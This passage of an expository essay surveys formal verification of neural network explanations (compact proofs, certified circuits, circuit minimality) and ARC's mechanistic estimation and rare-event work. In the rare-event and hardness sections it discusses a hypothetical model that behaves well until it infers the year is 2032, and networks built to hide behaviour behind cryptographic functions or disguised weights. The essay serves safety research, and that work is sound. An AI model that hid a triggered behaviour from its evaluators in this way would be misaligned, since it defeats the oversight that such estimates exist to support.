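Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as pessimal ablation. The parts that the explanation leaves out take whatever values would do the most damage, rather than averages or values from random inputs. C counts a sequence as correct only if the network would still answer correctly with those values.

This prevents errors from cancelling out. If an explanation leaves out two heads with opposite effects, the proof must allow for the case where the harmful head has its largest possible effect and the other has none. The guarantee will be low until someone explains why the two effects balance.

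A loose guarantee, one far below the true accuracy, can therefore be a sign that the explanation is unfaithful. Gross and colleagues looked for this connection in the 151 networks, whose attention tables fit the single pattern to different degrees. Within one type of proof, networks with a better fit tended to have higher guarantees, and the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

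But a guarantee can also be loose because the algebra is crude. The refinement described above doubled the guarantee without any change to the networks. A low guarantee is therefore a reason to look for something missing from the explanation, but not proof that anything is missing. Comparisons also need to be between proofs of similar length. Across all 102 strategies, those that use more of the explanation have lower guarantees on average, because they simplify the network more.

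### Errors that multiply

The most serious problem appears when a proof has to combine several small errors. After C removes the main patterns from each of the four matrices behind the attention table, what remains looks like random noise. Its effect is small, since the remaining values within any row of the table differ by at most about 2. But C can establish this only by multiplying the four matrices, which is the work it is meant to avoid.

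It could instead calculate the most that each matrix can stretch any list of numbers. For the four remainders, these limits are about 3.8, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.8. Multiplying them together, and then by a small conversion factor, gives a limit of about 47 on the difference within a row. The true difference is much smaller because the lists that one matrix stretches most are not the ones that the next matrix stretches most. Calculating the matrix limits in a way that takes less computation gives a final limit of about 2,700, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

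Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors. They later found better ways to limit this error, but the one that needed the least computation still reduced the guarantee to around 30%. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up from one part of a network to the next. If so, a better understanding of the network wouldn't help.

The problem is likely to get worse with depth. If a proof overstated the error by a factor of only two at each layer, and the factors multiplied, it would overstate the error about a billion times after 30 layers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including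 those that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. (The next section covers ARC's alternative, which gives up worst-case guarantees.)

### Networks with an MLP layer

The transformers that find the largest number have no MLPs. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The networks' main task was to combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering that has the same effect. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 pairs.

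Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the networks instead work with cosets, which are certain subsets of the reorderings. Wu and colleagues found that the weights contain small sets of vectors that the reorderings permute, a structure both earlier groups had missed. In the simplest case, there are five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and each reordering permutes them as it permutes the five objects. The network has a unit for every pair of these vectors, and together the units give the highest score to the right answer.

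According to this explanation, the score that the network gives a possible answer z for the inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, where ⋆ combines two reorderings and x⁻¹ undoes x. This expression leaves every object in its place exactly when z is the right answer. For any x and y, the 120 possible answers get the same 120 scores in a different order. The difference between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score is therefore the same for every pair, so a program can calculate it once instead of 14,400 times.

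Real networks follow this pattern only approximately. The program therefore uses the explanation to build an idealised network, calculates the lead in that network, and then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If a difference that large could not overturn the lead, the real network is right about that pair.

Wu and colleagues require the program to return a valid guarantee even when the explanation it receives is false. Otherwise, someone could submit the claim that the accuracy is 100% as an explanation, and the program would return it as a guarantee. With their explanation, the program runs three times faster than trying every pair, and it guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. For the rest, the guarantee was lower, because the explanation didn't fit the networks closely enough or because the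 proof was too crude. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone, which suggests that those explanations were incomplete, although someone might still find a proof that uses them.

In 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied a similar network that adds numbers as on a clock face, starting again from zero after reaching a maximum. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip's team found that the ReLU units approximate an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. They used this to calculate an upper limit on the network's error in linear time, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

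### What a neural network verifier does

All these tasks have an exact mathematical definition of the right answer, but nobody has one for a task like recognising a cat. Even without such a definition, a proof can compare a circuit with the network it came from, and general tools for this already exist.

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's outputs meet a condition for every input in a given region. For example, the region could contain all images that differ from a photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the condition could be that the network gives them all the same label. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes how a verifier calculates lower and upper limits for each layer in turn. If these limits are enough to establish the condition, the proof is complete. If they are too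 wide, the verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again.

For example, a network might calculate 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the condition might be that the output is always positive. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove the condition. The verifier then splits the problem according to the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, the second term is 0, and if x < 0, the first term is 0. In both cases the output is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the condition holds for every x in the region. The first attempt failed because it allowed both terms to be 1 at once, which can't happen.

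Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided units could require 2⁵⁰ cases. In practice, verifiers have a time limit. They return a proof, an input that breaks the condition, or no answer. (Verifiers can also contain mistakes, which a later section takes up.)

### Certified circuits

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to find circuits in image classifiers. A verifier normally examines a single network, so they join the full network and a copy that contains only the circuit into one larger network. The verifier can then check whether the outputs of the two halves ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

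They define two guarantees. For input robustness, the full network and the circuit receive the same image, and the parts outside the circuit are held at fixed values, usually zero. The two outputs must differ by no more than the tolerance for every image in the region. For patching robustness, the circuit receives one fixed image while the full network receives any image in the region, and the parts outside the circuit take the values they have in the full network on that second image. This covers every patch from the region, whereas causal scrubbing tries only a random selection.

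To find a circuit, the method starts with the full network and goes through its parts one by one, removing a part only if the remaining circuit still passes the check. Hadad and colleagues compared two versions, one that checks the outputs only on sample images and one that uses the verifier. They then tested whether the resulting circuits were input-robust.

| Network's task and number of parts | Size of sampled circuit | Robust sampled circuits | Size of certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
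|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs, 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs, 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft, 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sizes and times are averages. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of its circuits were robust. All the certified circuits were robust, as the method guarantees, and they were only slightly larger. Patching gave similar results. When the search replaced missing parts with zeros or averages, between 33% and 63% of the circuits were robust, depending on the network. All the certified circuits were again robust, but they took up to 90 minutes each.

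The low figures for sampling show that agreement on a few images can disappear after changes too small to matter to a person. These circuits may still be right about the original images, which are all the sampling method checked.

Certification also guarantees less than the word might suggest. Each classifier circuit is certified only for three images from one class and slight variations of them, and the check applies only to the score of the correct class. For digits, this score may differ from the full network's by up to 2 and the other scores can change freely, so a certified circuit could choose a different digit from the full network. A stricter condition would prevent this, but someone has to notice that it is missing, which is another case of the specification gap.

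Extending the guarantee to more images can make the circuit useless as an explanation, because the circuit may have to include nearly the whole network to remain faithful. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel in the digits task to vary five times as much, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified circuits grew from an average of about 16 neurons to 29, out of 31.

### How small a circuit is

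People usually prefer smaller circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six parts calculate the following values:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six values. Any value that occurs twice cancels out, so the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful in this example if it also gives x₂ for every input.

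| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The whole network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, even though v₆ does nothing. (Hadad and colleagues use the circuit made of the first five parts as their example, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one part breaks it.) The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ fails if either v₂ or v₃ is missing but works without both, because they only cancel each other. Removing one part at a time would never show that both can be removed.

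The circuit v₂, v₄ gives x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), which equals x₂, and neither part is enough by itself. Yet it shares no parts with v₁, which also gives x₂ by itself. The toy network has five subset-minimal circuits, so even requiring subset-minimality doesn't identify a single explanation. The smallest circuit is unique here, but it may not be in other networks.

Stronger grades take more work to establish. With n parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about log₂ n checks, because each check can halve the range of candidates. Going through the parts repeatedly until no single part can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but may take around n² checks.

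A single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never breaks it. This property fails in the toy network, where v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds if the circuit check requires both input and patching robustness, the patches come from a region at least as large as the inputs, and the parts' values from different images can be combined freely. The last condition is demanding because a real network may never produce some of those combinations.

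To look for the smallest circuit, they collect blocking sets, which are groups of parts that break the network if all of them are missing. If adding parts never breaks a circuit, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. So no faithful circuit can be smaller than the smallest selection that includes a part from every known blocking set. If the verifier certifies a circuit of that size, no smaller faithful circuit exists. The verifier certified such a circuit in some of their experiments on digits.

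### What hardness results imply

A network with 72 filters has 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible circuits, too many to find the smallest by trying them all. There may be no method that is always much faster. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard such searches are. Hadad and colleagues cite the paper among work showing that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable, meaning that the computing time grows too fast to be practical. They also take the logarithmic search for quasi-minimal circuits from it.

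Checking a single circuit can be hard too. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, which means a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Finding the smallest set of parts that covers all blocking sets is similarly hard in general.

These are worst-case results, and they apply to people and AI agents as much as to verifiers. A claim that an agent has found the smallest circuit in a large network needs a proof, such as a matching lower bound on circuit size, however capable the agent is.

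But the results don't show that any particular network is hard to analyse. Trained networks may be much easier to analyse than the worst ones, and programs for NP-hard problems often solve large practical examples. However, someone who wanted to hide a behaviour could deliberately build a difficult network, for instance by making the behaviour depend on a cryptographic function. Experience with ordinary networks would then be a poor guide to how hard that network is to analyse.

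Proving a true explanation can also be harder than refuting a false one. If a verifier finds an image on which the circuit and the network disagree, anyone can confirm this quickly by running both. If no such image exists, the proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases, and the verifier may be unable to complete it.

### The size of networks within reach

Certified circuits and compact proofs have so far covered only small networks. The largest network Hadad and colleagues analysed has 72 filters, and Gross and colleagues' transformers have a few thousand weights. Verifiers can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues say transformers remain a major challenge.

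Proofs about individual inputs work on larger networks. De Palma and colleagues produce verified explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units, including a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. These explanations identify which pixels matter to a classification but don't describe how the network works internally. Roughly, a pixel is excluded from the explanation if the verifier can prove that small changes to it and the other excluded pixels, made together, never alter the label.

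At this size, the verifier often runs out of time before determining whether a pixel matters. Earlier methods included such pixels in the explanation, so a reader couldn't distinguish them from pixels that the verifier had shown to matter. In an example with nine input features, one such method lists three as the explanation, although the verifier found a change of label for only one of them. De Palma and colleagues report undecided features separately. For one image of a digit, this reduced the explanation from much of the picture to a few pixels shown to matter, with a larger group reported as undecided.

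The digit classifier also came from research on training networks to be easy to verify, which developers of language models don't generally do. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, not many more than the classifier has ReLUs. But a language model reuses every neuron at each token, and its attention heads multiply activations by one another, which makes it much harder to keep the limits tight.

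## Mechanistic estimates: explanations written for algorithms

Because worst-case guarantees become too weak to be useful for large networks, ARC wants a best guess instead. Its goal is a mechanistic estimate, in which an algorithm deduces a network's average output from the network's structure, not from sampled runs. The algorithm may also need an explanation of that structure. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, because only the algorithm has to read it. People would therefore have to judge the explanation by the estimates it leads to. (Whether an algorithm's grasp of a network counts as understanding is a question for a later section.)

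### The presumption of independence

Mechanistic estimates start from the presumption of independence, treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds structure that relates them. Mathematicians often reason this way informally. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that figure. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) discusses how to make such reasoning precise.

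An estimate of this kind, unlike a proof, is open to revision. Take the logic circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is independently true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so an estimate that treats the brackets as independent predicts that the circuit outputs "true" 1/16 of the time. But both brackets contain x₂, so only three inputs have to be true, which happens 1/8 of the time. Someone who notices the shared input can correct the estimate.

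ARC tried this approach on the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Its analysis roughly follows the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues, but it approximates the small error terms, while the proof has to assume the worst case. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did. However, the estimates could be too high if errors that ARC treated as unrelated reinforced one another.

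ARC is most interested in very rare events. Suppose that a program checks a model's outputs for catastrophes and raises the alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. An investigator needs about a million samples to see each condition once, or three million in total, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ to find one catastrophe. A precise estimate would take more than three million samples, because seeing a condition once gives only a rough idea of its probability, but it would still take far fewer than 10¹⁸.

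The saving depends entirely on independence, which the investigator can't establish from three million samples. Suppose instead that the second condition holds for 1% of the inputs that meet the first, and the third for 1% of the inputs that meet both. Each condition could still hold for one input in a million overall. But the probability of a catastrophe would be 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred million times higher, and the investigator would probably never see even two conditions hold at once. So the evidence for independence has to come from knowing how the network works.

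### Propagating averages through a network

The basic method is to describe the distribution of a network's inputs, estimate how the first layer changes it, and continue layer by layer to the output. In a simple example, the input x comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), the two hidden units are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output is ReLU(a + b − 1).

Mean propagation tracks only averages. Both a and b average 0.399, so a + b − 1 averages −0.202. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the estimated output is 0. This is too low, because a + b − 1 is positive for some inputs.

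It helps to track how much each quantity varies. The variance of a is 0.341, and so is that of b. If a and b were unrelated, a + b − 1 would have a variance of 0.682 and a standard deviation of 0.826. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the average after ReLU is

m · Φ(m/s) + s · φ(m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. With m = −0.202 and s = 0.826, the formula gives 0.238.

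But a and b are related, since one is always zero when the other is positive. Their covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, is −0.159. Covariance propagation includes this term, which reduces the variance of a + b − 1 to about 0.36. The estimate becomes 0.153, and the true average is 0.167.

The remaining error comes from treating a + b − 1 as normal, although it cannot fall below −1 and has a long upper tail. Statisticians describe such departures from normality with cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness. For a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. Cumulant propagation generalises the method by tracking cumulants up to a chosen order.

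| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means | 0 |
| Means and variances, with a and b treated as unrelated | 0.238 |
| Means, variances and covariance | 0.153 |
| The same, with a third-order correction | 0.165 |
| The same, with third- and fourth-order corrections | 0.158 |
| True value | 0.167 |

The fourth-order correction makes the estimate worse. Adding detail doesn't guarantee a better estimate in a network this narrow, because the combined output of a few units can have a distribution far from a bell curve.

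### The matching sampling principle

A mechanistic estimate can still be a bad one, so ARC judges these estimates by comparing them with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

Let M be a network with weights θ, π an explanation, and G an algorithm that produces estimates. A tolerance, ε, sets how accurate the estimate must be. In ARC's first version, every architecture has an algorithm G such that, for any weights θ, there is an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every ε, G then has to meet three conditions:

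- Its running time is at most a fixed multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² random inputs. For example, if ε is 0.01, G gets about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

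This version has a loophole. The explanation could simply contain the network's average output, and G could copy it. To close the loophole, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws c at random, and G must then estimate the average output over x for that particular c. The error condition becomes

E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x[M(c, x)] ]

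where E_c and E_x are averages over c and x. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, and an explanation no longer than the network can't list all the answers. The condition applies to the average over c because a few contexts may be impossibly hard. For instance, c could itself encode an arbitrary program for the network to run, about which π contains nothing.

ARC believes the principle because a departure from a simple estimate must have a cause. Suppose mean propagation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits will output 1 half the time, but the circuit actually does so 49% of the time. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs, which an explanation can describe. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then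 needs to include only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G can try all 1,024 combinations. If G has time for only 512, it can treat the rest as 50/50, which is slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures only that estimates can match sampling in general, though it expects them to do much better on highly structured networks.

The conjecture is bold. It implies, for example, that an algorithm could estimate how often one chess network beats another by analyzing the rules of chess and the networks' weights, without having the networks play.

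### What counts as mechanistic

The third condition has no formal definition. ARC's working rule is that an estimate must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate counts only the hundred known cases, so for a network with n input bits it gives 100/2ⁿ, which is practically still 0. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is badly wrong, and it stays wrong until the algorithm receives an explanation of why the network does so.

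In other cases, it helps that a mechanistic estimate moves little from its starting value in response to samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026 by one of ARC's researchers, gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone tries 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, sampling gives an average of 0.04. The mechanistic estimate starts from 0 and treats the scores as unrelated, so it leaves the untried numbers at 0 and divides the 40 by a billion instead of by 1,000. The true average is very close to 0. The 1,000 numbers may be chosen at random in either case, because whether an estimate is mechanistic depends on how it infers the average from them.

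Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, concedes that outsiders can't yet check whether a method counts as mechanistic, though he says ARC now meets few borderline cases. Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the conjecture in general. This matters less for a single algorithm where sampling works, because people can measure its errors. For events too rare to sample, the main reason to trust the estimate is that it follows from the network's structure, and "mechanistic" is supposed to mean that it does.

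### Surprise accounting

ARC also has a stricter standard, surprise accounting, which measures how much of a network's behaviour still looks like coincidence after someone has explained it. It adds two amounts, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first amount is one bit for each yes-or-no fact about the network that the explanation relies on and that was equally likely to be true or false. The second amount is how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts, measured in bits.

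ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit of eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Including this fact in the explanation takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107 bits.

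The top and bottom halves of the circuit also correspond, with AND and OR gates swapped and NOT gates following a matching pattern. Stating this takes 22 more bits. The correspondence means that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true and no surprise remains. The total falls to 23 bits.

The pattern of NOT gates makes up most of the explanation, accounting for 15 of those 22 bits, but on its own it reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A researcher who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the pattern was irrelevant.

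ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that produced the network. Choosing one network out of 2⁴⁰ candidates takes 40 bits of optimisation, which can account for about 40 bits of apparent coincidence. If the total surprise is higher, the network probably has some structure that nobody has found. The explanation doesn't have to be elegant, so if a network has memorised unrelated facts, a table of those facts is good enough as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

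The weakness of this standard is that someone has to decide which facts about a network are coincidences and how much optimisation the training applied. The size of the weights in bits gives only an upper limit on the amount of optimisation. ARC therefore relies more on comparing the estimates' errors with those of sampling, which it generally considers an easier test to pass.

### Wide networks with random weights

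ARC's most complete result so far concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates the average of each output without running the network.

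The presumption of independence is nearly true in such networks. With n neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so it shrinks as the network gets wider. But a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink, and neither do other cumulants that involve the same neuron several times, so the team calculates these terms more carefully. When they left out this refinement and a related one, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

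For networks of a fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem applies when the width is large enough and ε² is at most about 1/n². It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though the team believes it can extend the proof.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random networks for each configuration. It compared the algorithm with sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations, and measured the error of both against the results of running each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) inputs. At width 256, the algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower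 with four. With eight layers, it began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. In practice the algorithm is often slower than sampling even where it needs fewer operations, because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody has seriously optimised the code.

Depth is the main difficulty. The team conjectures that the squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. At that rate, going from 4 to 32 layers at the same width would multiply the squared error by 512 when K is 3. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a public competition to improve the algorithms. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks had 8 layers in the warm-up and 32 in the first main phase, which began on 18 June. In both rounds, contestants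 could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the network.

### Estimating rare events

Low probability estimation estimates the probability of events too rare to appear in a practical number of samples. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could write newspaper articles with that date, but the model might detect inconsistencies and classify the articles as fake. They could instead randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a tiny fraction of the articles would be convincing. Sampling would probably miss those articles, but an estimate based on the model's internals might account for them.

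Wu and colleagues tested this on random networks with four hidden layers. The last hidden layer outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability of a rare event. The algorithm used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Sampling that many times does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and it continued to beat the other methods until the probability fell to about one in 50 million.

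An earlier experiment that Hilton describes went less well. He and Gabriel Wu used small transformer language models with one, two or four layers, and treated the model's choice of a particular unlikely token as the catastrophe. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method that used the models' internals split the activations in the last hidden layer into two parts and assumed they were independent. It then combined every first part with every second part, which turned 100,000 samples into 10 billion artificial ones.

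That method beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that bias. Importance sampling treats the model largely as a black box, so here choosing better inputs improved the estimates more than making a simple assumption about the model's structure. The result may not generalize to methods that use more than the last layer. The ground truth is also weak for the rarest tokens, because it came from a billion samples, in which a one-in-a-billion event occurs about once.

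### AlgZoo

Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that a good estimate has to take into account. In January 2026 ARC released a collection of very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes in detail three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each is a recurrent network, which reads the numbers one at a time and updates a set of hidden neurons after each one.

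The smallest of the three networks has 10 parameters and two hidden neurons, and its task is to find the smaller of two numbers. It makes a mistake on about one pair in 13,000. ARC showed that the plane of inputs divides into six wedges, and that within each wedge the difference between the two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients a₀ and a₁. In four wedges, the larger coefficient is the one that makes the answer right. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. This slight mismatch creates slivers where the network gets the answer wrong, and they make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the inputs, or one in 13,000. This estimate matches the measured error rate and takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

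The total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the first four wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly applied that much optimisation, so it considers the network fully understood.

The next network has 32 parameters and four hidden neurons, and is right on 98.5% of lists of three numbers. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases to check, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC says that it more or less understands this network, the largest for which it makes that claim.

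The third network has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, and is right on 95.3% of lists of ten numbers. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with a maximum, and for two of them that maximum leaves out one particular earlier number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate.

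ARC doesn't consider this analysis a success, although it would count as one in many interpretability papers. The other 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected and remain unexplained, and the analysis doesn't lead to a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy. It shows how a network could do the task but doesn't account for how often this one fails. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

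A reader has since claimed to have done so in a comment on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026). According to the AI-written summary the reader posted there, an exact calculation from the weights gives an accuracy of 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure. The code is private, and nobody has publicly confirmed the result. Even with a million samples, a sampled accuracy would typically differ from the true one by about 0.0002, so a match to six decimal places suggests that the calculation used the same samples.

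### Whether anyone can find the explanations

In its basic form, the matching sampling principle is only the claim that a suitable explanation exists. ARC therefore has a second version, in which an algorithm that finds the explanation runs alongside training and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, producing an explained network would take twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

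ARC doubts this part of the programme most. Christiano, who returned as its executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less likely than not that finding an explanation is nearly as easy as finding the network. He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of turning structure into useful advice, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

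Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, studying them would not help. ARC's answer is to watch training and record structure as it forms. This might defeat the disguise, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights could not do it.

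ARC also doesn't require the estimating algorithm to check the explanation. Suppose that training tried many random networks and kept one whose average output was unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm could observe this but would have no short way to demonstrate it, so the estimating algorithm has to accept it unchecked. Checking could multiply the running time by the length of the weights, which ARC doubts would be feasible. Without checking, a false explanation can make an estimate wrong in either direction, whereas in a compact proof it can only weaken the guarantee. People would therefore have to trust the program that produced the explanation, so ARC's plan is unsuitable for explanations from an untrusted agent unless something else checks them.

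Random networks, where the algorithms work well, need no explanation. ARC compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a method for updating an explanation after each small change to the network during training. In a trained network, a few higher-order cumulants may matter much more than the rest, and the explanation would have to identify them. When Wu and colleagues trained a small network using their estimates, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. AIcrowd describes such methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

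Real inputs add a further difficulty, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often its users ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples. It argues that the world's data has not been shaped to look good to examiners, as the model may have been by training. ARC has done little concrete work on this so far.

### Testing an estimate against samples

Even on random networks, the theorem guarantees a small error only on average. The estimate for a particular network could be far off, and the algorithm's output would not show it. ARC replies that in mathematics, as in machine learning, we usually can't prove that structure is absent, so the best assurance available is a thorough search for it. This reasonably describes how scientists come to trust an explanation, but it gives a reader no way to judge how thorough a search was, or how wrong the estimate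 will be if the search missed something.

Where sampling is possible, anyone can compare the estimate with the sampled average without reading the explanation. The comparison should cover many networks, since one estimate can be right by luck or because its author already knew the answer. For the 432-parameter network, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, estimating the accuracy of each altered copy, and averaging the squared errors. Retraining the network from different random starting points is a better test but takes more computation.

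Samples can also test estimates of fairly rare events. In 17 billion samples, an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about 17 times, which is enough to measure its probability to within roughly 25%. For an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, the only evidence that the estimate is accurate is that the method worked on more common events. Relying on that evidence means assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones, an assumption ARC forbids inside the estimate. The assumption is more plausible for random networks, where common and rare outputs arise in much the same way. In a trained network, a rare behaviour may have its own mechanism, as it would in the model that waits for 2032. Accurate estimates of ordinary behaviour wouldn't show that the algorithm had found that mechanism.

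People can still test parts of such an estimate. In the example with three conditions, an investigator could run 100 million inputs, collect the 100 or so that meet the first condition, and count how many also meet the second. If none do, the second condition probably holds for less than 3% of the inputs that meet the first, by the 3/n rule for spot checks. That would rule out the strongest kinds of dependence. But it would only show that the probability of meeting both conditions is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, while the presumption of independence puts it at 10⁻¹².

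## Small trusted checkers for large untrusted analyses

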